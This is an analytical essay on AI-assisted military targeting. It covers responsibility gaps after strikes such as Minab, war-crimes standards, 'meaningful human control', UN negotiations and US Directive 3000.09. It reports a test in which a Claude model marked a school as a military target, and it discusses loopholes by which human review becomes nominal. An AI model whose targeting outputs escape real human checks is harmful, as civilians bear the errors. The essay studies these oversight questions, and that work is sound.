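In a more recent test, Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, gave several models public satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 that included the Minab school, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials, more often than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The photographs showed the wall between the school and the base, so a recent picture may not be enough to prevent this error if the AI doesn't recognise what has changed.

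The test does not show that any of these models contributed to the real strike. The models had much less information than a targeting team would have, and they were sometimes asked for exactly three targets, which may have made them more likely to mark doubtful buildings. Without results from human analysts on the same photographs, the test can't show whether people would have done better.

CENTCOM has tightened its targeting procedures since the Minab school strike and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Palantir's new tools for Maven re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many bad targets they missed or how many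 valid ones they flagged.

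## Who is responsible when an AI-assisted strike goes wrong?

Accounts of the Minab strike spread the blame among people who never corrected a record, staff who expected Maven to flag the error, and officials who bypassed warnings. When many people each contribute a little to a disaster, it may be unfair to punish any one of them for all of it. This may leave a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

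### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this gap in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. People who make or operate a machine are normally responsible for what it does because they control it. Matthias argued that they lose some of that control when a machine can change its own behaviour in use, so it is unfair to blame them for everything it does.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, raised a similar problem about war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that armies should not use such a machine:

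1. To fight a just war, an army must ensure that someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes. It owes its enemies that much respect, and it owes their relatives an explanation.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for the bombing if they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned to act in ways they couldn't predict. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.
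3. The commander can't fairly answer for it either, because the machine chose its own target.
4. The machine can't answer for it, because punishment only makes sense for something that can suffer.
5. Nobody can fairly answer for the bombing, so using the machine is wrong.

Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war. His first premise rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

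One reply is that the commander can still be held responsible for deciding to use the machine. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, because they accepted that risk. Sparrow agrees that this works for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but thinks blaming the commander becomes unfair as machines make more of their own choices. The commander does seem responsible for taking the risk, but not for the massacre. Sending out a machine that nobody can predict is reckless, but it is not the same as ordering the killing of prisoners.

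Developers may also be responsible. Heller (2023) imagines an autonomous weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested it did. A court could then convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. Such convictions would fill the gap in responsibility only when someone knew about the flaw.

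One can also reject the first premise. Heller quotes the philosopher Vincent Müller, who considers a principle that allows no responsibility gaps "untenable in practice". Many people living near the fighting would presumably still prefer a weapon that killed half as many civilians as soldiers would, even if nobody could be held responsible for some of those deaths.

Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force would avoid his dilemma for a while. But he noticed that a version of it remains when that person depends on AI. He asks whether we can still blame a fighter pilot if the software that marks aircraft as friend or foe gets one wrong. The lawyer Abhimanyu Jain, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (2021), describes a similar gap in responsibility, both when an algorithm carries out an attack and when a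 human relies on an algorithm. An officer who approves a target from Maven is in much the same position as Sparrow's pilot.

### What the approver must have known

Suppose targeting software lists a clinic as a militia headquarters, and an officer approves a strike on it. To convict the officer of a war crime, a prosecutor has to prove what the officer intended and knew, as well as what the missile hit.

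The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. Recklessness, which means seeing a risk and taking it anyway, is not enough. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that the court confirmed this in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Customary international law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as binding, sometimes allows convictions for recklessness, according to Heller. But an officer who makes an honest mistake about the target cannot be convicted, even if he was grossly negligent. Heller's example is a soldier who fires on a Red Cross ambulance because he genuinely believes it is a tank.

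A state can break the law of armed conflict even when none of its officers has committed a war crime. The table shows roughly how the law would apply to the clinic case.

| What the officer believed | War crime by the officer? | Breach by the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Knew it was a clinic | Yes | Yes |
| Suspected it might be one, and didn't check | Not under the Rome Statute, possibly under customary law | Yes, if a check was feasible |
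| Trusted the software and skipped a feasible check | No | Yes |
| Trusted the software after every feasible check | No | Disputed |

Officers who act on a faulty recommendation will mostly fall into the last two rows. Even an officer who bypassed alerts, as officials reportedly did before the Minab strike, might not fall into the second row. A general reminder that a record is old makes an officer aware of some risk, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the officer thought the building might be civilian.

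Lowering the standard to recklessness would therefore catch fewer people than it seems. The legal scholar Marta Bo argued in a 2021 article, summarised by the Asser Institute, that most cases involving users of such systems might not meet even the lower standards. The systems change what their users can understand. Automation bias could even help the defence, because an officer who trusted the software completely never consciously took a risk. Armed forces can still discipline people for negligence under their own rules, but that is much less serious than a war crimes conviction.

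### What command responsibility adds

The officer's commander can also be guilty for failing to prevent or punish crimes by the forces under their control. A military commander is liable if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes, so negligence is enough. A civilian superior is liable only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them.

Command responsibility covers careless commanders, but only if a subordinate committed a crime, and software doesn't count as a subordinate. If the officer who bombed the clinic made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. A commander could therefore set a pace at which nobody has time to check anything without being liable under this doctrine, as long as the staff sincerely believed what was on their screens.

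Command responsibility is more useful when somebody did know and investigators can't tell who. Critics of autonomous weapons call this the problem of "many hands", because programmers, analysts, operators and commanders can all blame each other. Heller points out that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia didn't require prosecutors to name the perpetrator if they could show that the person belonged to a group under the commander's control. If one of 20 people in a targeting cell knew that the building was a clinic, uncertainty about which one wouldn't necessarily protect their commander from conviction. A commander will also find it harder to plead ignorance after the first such crime.

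### What the state still owes

States are responsible for what their armed forces do, whether or not they use AI. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that AI raises no unique problems here, because a commander must still authorise the use of a weapon. But a state is legally responsible only if it broke a rule, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks one.

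Pacholska illustrates the dispute with an invented case. Villagers flee an armed group at night, carrying machetes to protect themselves, and run towards a foreign military base. The base's defence system flags them as a threat because they are armed, inside the perimeter and not heeding warnings. The commander asks human sentries to look, and they confirm that the group seems hostile. The commander then authorises the system to fire.

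Some scholars think this breaks the principle of distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at military targets, because the treaties prohibit attacks on civilians without mentioning the attacker's intent. Others think that directing an attack at civilians implies some intent to do so. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view. A commission on claims from the Eritrea-Ethiopia war took it in 2005, as did Britain's High Court in 2017, and it appears in the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States. On that view, the villagers' deaths would not breach the duty of distinction, and a human check would not have helped close the gap in responsibility.

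The state's position is much weaker if its forces skipped a feasible check. Pacholska cites the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which the attackers had mistaken for a Taliban-held building. Lawyers commonly treat such a failure as a breach of both the duty to take precautions and the principle of distinction. Even then, the United States paid the victims "condolence" money without admitting legal responsibility. Very few tribunals can judge how a state conducts hostilities, so victims often depend on what the state chooses to give them.

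### Are these gaps peculiar to machines?

In 2015, Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* described "significant hurdles" to holding anyone personally accountable for what fully autonomous weapons do. Heller replies that the same accountability gap exists when people fight without such weapons. For example, a bomber crew is not guilty of a war crime if the wind unexpectedly carries bombs from a military base into a nearby neighbourhood. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50 percent of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. He argues that the accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if they make such mistakes more often than soldiers do.

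Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that the accountability gap predates AI but objects to treating it as inevitable. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how responsibility disappears in an ordinary air strike, where the person who estimates civilian deaths feels pressure from the commander to give an unrealistic figure, while the commander believes the information was good. AI adds more people to the chain, such as the workers who label a model's training images. Bo also thinks it makes little sense to compare human errors with machine errors when most military AI works alongside people. If an officer approves a strike on a clinic because the software labelled it a headquarters, and the software did so because an analyst never updated a database, then the officer, the software and the analyst all contributed to the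 error.

In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepts that people and AI need to be studied together. But he considers it an empirical question whether AI support makes targeting better or worse. He would put the burden of proof on any state that wants to use an autonomous weapon.

Heller is right that criminal law already excuses honest mistakes, so AI did not create this gap, but that is no reason to leave it. Bo would put more legal emphasis on failures of supervision and on which risks people could foresee. Heller's comparison needs to cover the number of strikes as well as how often they go wrong. Armies can make that comparison only if they record when they used AI and what happened afterwards.

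### What the US military can't reconstruct

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike, on a parked car in Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. That month, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally.

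According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), reporters asked a military spokesperson whether AI had contributed to the strike. The spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found no indication of AI "at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. If the second answer is right, the first is weak evidence that AI wasn't used, because the investigators might have found no sign of it simply because nobody had recorded it. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found that they don't examine the technology used to choose targets. Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence that explained nothing about the strike, and his brother says they received no compensation.

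Heller expects that deliberately using an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime would leave a trace in the weapon's system. That is plausible, but the al-Rawi case suggests that the military may be unable to link a mistaken strike to the software that helped choose the target, even when it admits the death.

The Pentagon has also cut back the staff and data it would need to investigate such deaths. Until 2025, it had made progress on its 2022 plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm, such as setting up a steering committee and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). In May 2026, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that the department had since lost or reassigned staff and stopped paying for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, and that the steering committee no longer met. None of the plan's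 11 main objectives was complete, Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون* reported.

The centre shrank from 40 people to nine, and the remaining staff said they were not allowed to investigate incidents like the Minab strike, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. Federal law requires the Pentagon to run the centre. Just Security concludes from the inspector general's report that the department is violating its own policy and federal law.

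Two criticisms of the report suggest that its findings are, if anything, too mild. Just Security notes concerns that the inspector general's office may not be politically independent. The Intercept (2026) reports that the centre's former head of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

The lost data matters for accountability. According to The Intercept, the commander overseeing the Iran war said on the day the report came out that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The defunded platform could have helped corroborate them.

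The Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Truthout) reports that service members also use Maven to assess the civilians around a target. A defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians, but that depends on whether it draws on information that the original target list left out. The Pentagon may restore part of the civilian-protection programme, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

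### What an audit could show

Witnesses at the September 2026 hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission proposed ways to fill in the missing record. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA wants the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties to state whether AI contributed to an incident. The Pentagon admits that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting its strikes on boats (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Klasing's proposal could show how many of those deaths involved AI, but only if commands recorded its use at the time.

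Steve Feldstein, the former official who has criticised the military's reliance on targeting software, called for reviews after operations to check whether AI had identified targets correctly. Such reviews would supply some of the evidence that Heller's comparison needs. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that it can be hard to work out afterwards why a complex AI system made a recommendation, Military Times reported. Small changes in the input can also produce a very different output.

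An audit can be useful even if nobody can explain the model. Criminal liability depends on what people knew, so investigators mainly need to see what the officer saw. A log could record which picture was on the screen, how old it was, whether a warning appeared, who dismissed it and how long the officer took to decide. Prosecutors could use it to help convict an officer who ignored clear signs that the target was a clinic, and officers who never saw such signs could use it in their defense.

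### Whether a human approver closes the gap

Keeping a human approver helps establish responsibility if that person has enough time, information and authority to refuse. An officer who has an hour to decide and a recent picture of the target, but approves the strike without opening the picture, deserves blame. A war crimes court would probably still acquit the officer, but the army would have good grounds to punish them, and the victims' relatives would have a true account of who failed and how.

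An officer who has 20 seconds and sees only a name and a confidence level is what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the people who built it. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which pilots were still blamed even though automated systems had taken over more of the flying. She sees a similar tendency in some self-driving vehicle accidents.

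No court has yet shown whether this will happen with AI-assisted strikes. Bo knew of no war crimes prosecutions involving such systems when she wrote. The law on honest mistakes makes a wrongful conviction unlikely for an officer who approves a strike in 20 seconds. The greater risk is that the officer loses a career while the people who set the 20 seconds keep theirs. Pressing the approval button doesn't prove the officer's guilt, and Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

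The people higher up often know more about the risk. According to Israeli intelligence officers, the army knew that about 10 percent of the people Lavender marked were not militants. An officer approving one name could believe that the target was probably a militant. But if the army attacked 100 people from the list without further checks, and the errors were unrelated, the chance that all 100 were militants would be about 1 in 38,000. Whoever approved that policy would know that it was virtually certain to kill people the software had misidentified.

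It is unclear whether that would make the policymaker a war criminal. A defence lawyer could point out that every weapon sometimes misses, and that nobody treats artillery officers as murderers for knowing this. A prosecutor could answer that a shell misses by accident, whereas an army that attacks a wrongly listed person hits the person it aimed at.

People can be morally to blame for a strike even if no court has ruled on who is responsible. The philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale argue that few, if any, civilian deaths in American drone strikes are honest mistakes that excuse everyone involved, because the military's own practices distort what its members know. They hold both the military and some of its members responsible. On that view, the officer at the screen should answer for any check they could have made but didn't, and their superiors should answer for making other checks impossible.

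## What does "meaningful human control" mean, and does international law require it?

An officer can fairly be held responsible for a strike only if they had some real control over it. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons call such control "meaningful human control". No treaty in force requires it by name, but the law of war already requires some of the checks it would involve. Governments disagree about whether the law should require more.

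### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper about the UK government's policy on autonomous weapons. It wanted international law to require such control over every individual attack. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes said they expected most people to reject a machine that used force without any human control. They also argued that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't really controlling the attack. The word "meaningful" therefore excludes nominal review as well as fully autonomous attacks.

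Roff and Moyes wanted the technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its users to have accurate information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings. They also wanted users to have time to make a judgment and step in, and someone to be accountable for the result. These are sensible things to check, but they have no thresholds, so it is unclear whether 20 seconds is enough time for an officer or a name on a list is enough information.

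### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact definition in 2018. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility which holds, roughly, that people control what they do if they would act differently given a good reason to. A system is under meaningful human control, in their account, if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons for and against an action. The "system" includes the people and databases involved as well as the software.
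- **Tracing:** at least one person who designed or uses the system understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and understands that others may hold them responsible for it.

In the earlier example, targeting software lists a clinic as a militia headquarters. The fact that the building is a clinic is a reason not to attack it. The system tracks this reason if it would stop the strike, either because the approving officer would notice ambulances in a recent picture or because the software would take the building off the list. If the strike would go ahead anyway, the system fails to track the reason.

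| The officer's situation | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Has an hour, a recent picture, the authority to refuse and a good knowledge of the software's usual mistakes | Met | Met |
| Knows the records are old, but can't get a new picture or delay the strike | Not met | Met |
| Relies on software that reliably removes clinics, though nobody involved knows when it fails | Met | Not met |
| Has 20 seconds, and wrongly believes, like everyone else involved, that the software checks for clinics | Not met | Not met |

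The Minab strike fails the tracking condition because the attack went ahead even though the school's playground had been visible in satellite images for years and an analyst had recorded changes at the site. It also fails the tracing condition if staff expected Maven to flag old records and nobody involved knew that it would not.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. An autonomous weapon could in principle meet both, and an officer could approve an attack without meeting either. The theory is therefore better than the "loop" labels at identifying review that is only nominal. However, people disagree about which reasons are relevant, and a system could perfectly follow the reasons of a commander who accepts 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Tracing also requires only one person to understand the system, and that person could be an engineer on another continent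 even if the officer at the screen understands very little.

### What humanitarian law already requires

Most of the written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey are not parties to it, but customary law binds them to many of the same rules. The protocol's main requirements for an attack are:

- **Distinction:** armed forces may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. If they doubt whether a building such as a school is in military use, they must presume that it isn't.
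- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage".
- **Precautions:** the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to limit civilian harm. They must call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

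Under Article 36 of the protocol, from which the campaign group took its name, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must also determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

How much checking the law requires depends largely on what is "feasible", meaning practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Forces may have only a few seconds to check a missile launcher before it fires, but they can usually wait for a recent picture of a headquarters. The need to strike a thousand targets at once, before the enemy can disperse, could justify the timing of an attack, but it wouldn't excuse a failure to check the target list in the weeks before.

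The protocol puts these duties on people but doesn't prohibit them from using machines to carry out the duties. The lawyer Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military one, and identifying the specific person or object. An officer who approves a strike on a truck in a drone's video can do all of this before launch. If the officer instead sends an autonomous weapon to find any truck carrying rockets in a valley, nobody yet knows which truck it will hit. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual truck, so the officer can't fully discharge it when activating the weapon. Either a person has to remain able to check the target, or the weapon has to do the rest of the verification.

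Proportionality judgments are harder to hand over to a machine, because the value of a target depends on the commander's plans. Destroying a bridge may be very useful on Monday, when enemy tanks are about to cross it, and almost useless on Tuesday, when they have gone another way. A camera can't detect that change in value, so a person has to tell the system about it or make the judgment.

The duty to review new weapons suits shells better than software, because a shell stays the same after its review, while a software update can change which objects a model recognises. At a UN meeting in September 2026, the United States listed questions that still needed work, including when and how states should review modified systems. It is also unsettled whether software that only recommends targets requires such a review.

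### Why the talks leave out most decision support

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts (GGE) does the detailed work. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December 2025 draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. Maven combined with an ordinary bomber doesn't meet this description, because Maven recommends a target and an officer orders the attack.

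On the last day of the group's work, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the final definition should be read as applying to what a system is capable of, regardless of what its makers designed it for, according to an automatic UN transcript. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that military personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the weapon selects. The definition would apparently exclude a missile fired at five tanks that an officer picked out, but it would include one sent to find any tanks in the valley.

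This leaves a loophole for nominal review. If Maven suggested the five tanks and the officer approved them after a glance, the army could still say that its personnel had determined the targets. Rules written for autonomous weapons would then not apply to the weapon, even though the officer had contributed almost nothing to the choice.

An earlier draft might have partly filled the gap. It required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack, but American and Russian diplomats had the requirement removed, according to a Washington Post report cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. The draft dealt with autonomous weapons, so the requirement might not have applied to an ordinary air strike planned with Maven.

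A separate UN discussion covers military AI more broadly. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on it in Geneva, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The exchanges could cover decision support, but the resolution doesn't provide for negotiating rules. DiNapoli, the US Army lawyer who wants to abandon the "loop" labels, argues that the Pentagon should apply meaningful human control to the whole process of developing, selecting and engaging targets. He thinks it already does, but in a disjointed way.

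### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report sets out non-binding "elements" of a possible instrument. These elements define lethal autonomous weapons, affirm that humanitarian law applies to them, and include measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

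The elements also require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law. Human Rights Watch (2026) had wanted "human" to modify both "judgment" and "control". Greece also preferred the earlier wording, but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control of a weapon. If other states read it that way, an army that already believes it complies with humanitarian law would not need to change its practices.

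Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other states weakened the text before they accepted it. The final version does not mention ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Roff and Moyes had counted predictability and reliability among the qualities necessary for meaningful control.

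France named other omissions the following week, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Human Rights Watch had urged the group to keep an assurance that only a human could change them. Without such a limit, a drone sent after tanks in an empty valley might extend its search to the next village.

Austria said the agreed text fell well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria still considered the text a solid basis for negotiations. The United States praised it for explaining how control and human judgment support compliance with the law.

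### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, calling for negotiations on an instrument covering autonomous weapons. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states. Earlier resolutions on autonomous weapons had similar support, with 152 votes in 2023 and 166 in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch, and 164 in 2025.

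The number of states ready to negotiate has risen much faster, from 42 in September 2025 (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*) to 76 a year later. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 supporters of a treaty at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026.

But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama tried to launch negotiations but failed. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the discussions while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine.

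The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. The group will then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report.

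If the experts fail again in 2028, supporters could take the issue to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. A majority there could start negotiations without Russia or the United States, but the treaty would not bind either of them unless they joined. South Africa wants negotiations to begin but warned against moving them outside the convention, because rival processes could deepen the divisions.

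### What the main parties want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and those that target humans directly. The ICRC (2026) would also restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would rule out attacking a civilian truck that a militia has borrowed, because the truck is a lawful target only while the militia uses it, and a weapon might not detect when that use ends. The ICRC's main legal reason is that armed forces can't reliably protect civilians from a weapon whose effects they can't foresee or limit. It also objects on principle to handing life-and-death decisions to machines.

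Stop Killer Robots (2026) wants similar prohibitions. It argued to the expert group in March that nobody can be properly accountable for a weapon without meaningful control over it, and that such control requires users to understand how the weapon functions. Austria also argues that, without a treaty, each country will interpret the existing law in its own way, and the differences could undermine that law.

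The United States agrees that people remain responsible for complying with humanitarian law, but it has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. US policy requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment. American diplomats argued in 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the wording then under discussion, was a new term that humanitarian law doesn't require and that states interpret differently. They preferred to spell out the existing rules and specific measures that help armies follow them, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records. In September 2026 they asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings and specialised legal and technical subgroups.

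Russia also accepts that humanitarian law applies and that humans should control these weapons, but it wants each state to decide how. It sees no convincing reason for new restrictions and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the law is meant to prevent. If each state chooses its own method, an army could count a 20-second check as sufficient control, and other states would have no agreed standard for challenging it.

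Other governments are harder to place in these groups. The Guardian reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, and that China was willing to support a new protocol. But France had said two months earlier that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. India supports further discussion within the convention but doesn't want rules that stigmatise new technology or hinder legitimate research.

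### Whether the standard is too vague

The United States is right to complain that states interpret "meaningful human control" differently. One government may think it requires a person to approve every target, while another thinks it is enough for a commander to choose the area and the type of target beforehand. Both could sign a treaty containing that requirement without changing what they do.

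Defenders of "meaningful human control" can reply that existing law uses equally vague words. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are "excessive" or how many minutes of checking are "feasible", and few people think states should drop those rules. Vague terms also let one rule cover very different situations. A minimum of five minutes of checking per target would be impossible for a crew under missile attack and far too short before a strike on an apartment building. But military lawyers have spent decades working out what "feasible" and "excessive" mean, through manuals, training and some court judgments. "Meaningful human control" has no comparable body of practice, and few courts are in a position to build one.

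The better reply is to add specific duties to the general phrase. A treaty could require that the person approving a target see how old the evidence is, be able to refuse without a superior's permission, and know the system's error rate in similar conditions. DiNapoli offers a baseline test for American targeting. The United States says it favours specific measures too, so its part in September's removal of "reliable" and "traceable" is hard to defend on the grounds that the words were vague. Both are also open to interpretation, but engineers can test whether a weapon hits the right object 99 times in 100, or whether its records show who approved a target. Removing the words left states with more room to disagree about what control means.

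### Whether human control can make attacks worse

Another criticism is that human control can be harmful even when its meaning is clear. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) points out that some weapons may work better without a person. A ship's defences may have to react faster than any sailor can, and a pilot can't follow hundreds of drones that share information and change course together. If a weapon makes fewer mistakes when nobody intervenes, it is hard to justify intervening on grounds of safety. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled support this possibility, because people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better than they were.

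This argument is stronger against requiring a human to approve every shot than against human control in general. Aegis, an American naval defence system from the 1970s, can track and engage more than 100 targets at once. The commander decides beforehand how much autonomy it has against each kind of threat, and Davidovic accepts this as a form of human judgment. An army that wants to use her argument for a particular weapon would also need evidence that the weapon is more accurate on the targets it will face. No such evidence is public for Maven.

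Davidovic also worries that human control can be an illusion. She imagines targeting software that identifies lawful targets better than people do. In tests, the operators distrust it whenever a target is near something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. When the developers remove this misleading detail from the screen, the operators agree with the software more often and the test results improve. The operators still approve each target, but the developers have in effect designed the screen to get their agreement.

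The change would be reasonable if the object beside the target were never a school bus. But if it is a real one in one case out of 50 and the software misses it, an operator who could have stopped that strike no longer sees any reason to. This fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because the presence of children can no longer affect the decision. Developers could guard against this by including wrong recommendations in their tests and measuring how often operators reject them, as well as how often they accept correct ones. Davidovic's example is therefore a good objection to treating an approval as proof of control, but it also shows why a more demanding standard would be useful.

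Davidovic's most basic objection is to the idea that choosing each target matters morally in itself. A guard might shoot a man because he is in enemy territory, wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching the guard's base. An autonomous system might fire at anyone who meets the same description. She sees no significant moral difference between the two if the evidence is equally good.

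In practice the evidence may not be equally good. The guard can notice something the description left out, such as the man dropping the launcher and raising his hands. For the system to respond to this, whoever wrote the description must have anticipated it, and the system must recognise it. Sari's point that the duty to verify applies to the actual target supports keeping someone, or something, able to notice such a change. Davidovic could reply that a good enough machine would also recognise a surrender, and she would keep the human wherever that gave better results.

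Better machines might settle that part of the disagreement, but not the ICRC's objection to letting machines make life-and-death decisions. People who share that objection would oppose such weapons even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. They would have to accept that some civilians might die who would have lived if a machine had made the decision.

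## What do US and British rules require, and can an AI supplier ask for more?

US policy does not prohibit weapons that choose their own targets, contrary to some news reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress. The Pentagon allows such weapons if they meet the conditions in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision and also worked on the aircraft experiments on automation bias, called it "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

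### How the directive classifies weapons

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by what the operator decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and the category includes weapons that an operator can watch and stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks.

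New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials. The directive exempts some weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles under an operator's supervision, but only if they fire at objects, not people.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on one rocket truck that an officer picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone that searches a valley for any rocket truck | Autonomous | Yes |
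| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles unless a sailor stops it | Autonomous, supervised | No |
| A sentry gun that fires at people near a base unless a guard stops it | Autonomous, supervised | Yes |

The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, so, like the Geneva draft, it apparently doesn't cover Maven when an officer sends an ordinary bomber to a target Maven suggested. It also has the same loophole for nominal review, because a homing missile needs no senior review even if the officer only glanced at Maven's suggestion before accepting it.

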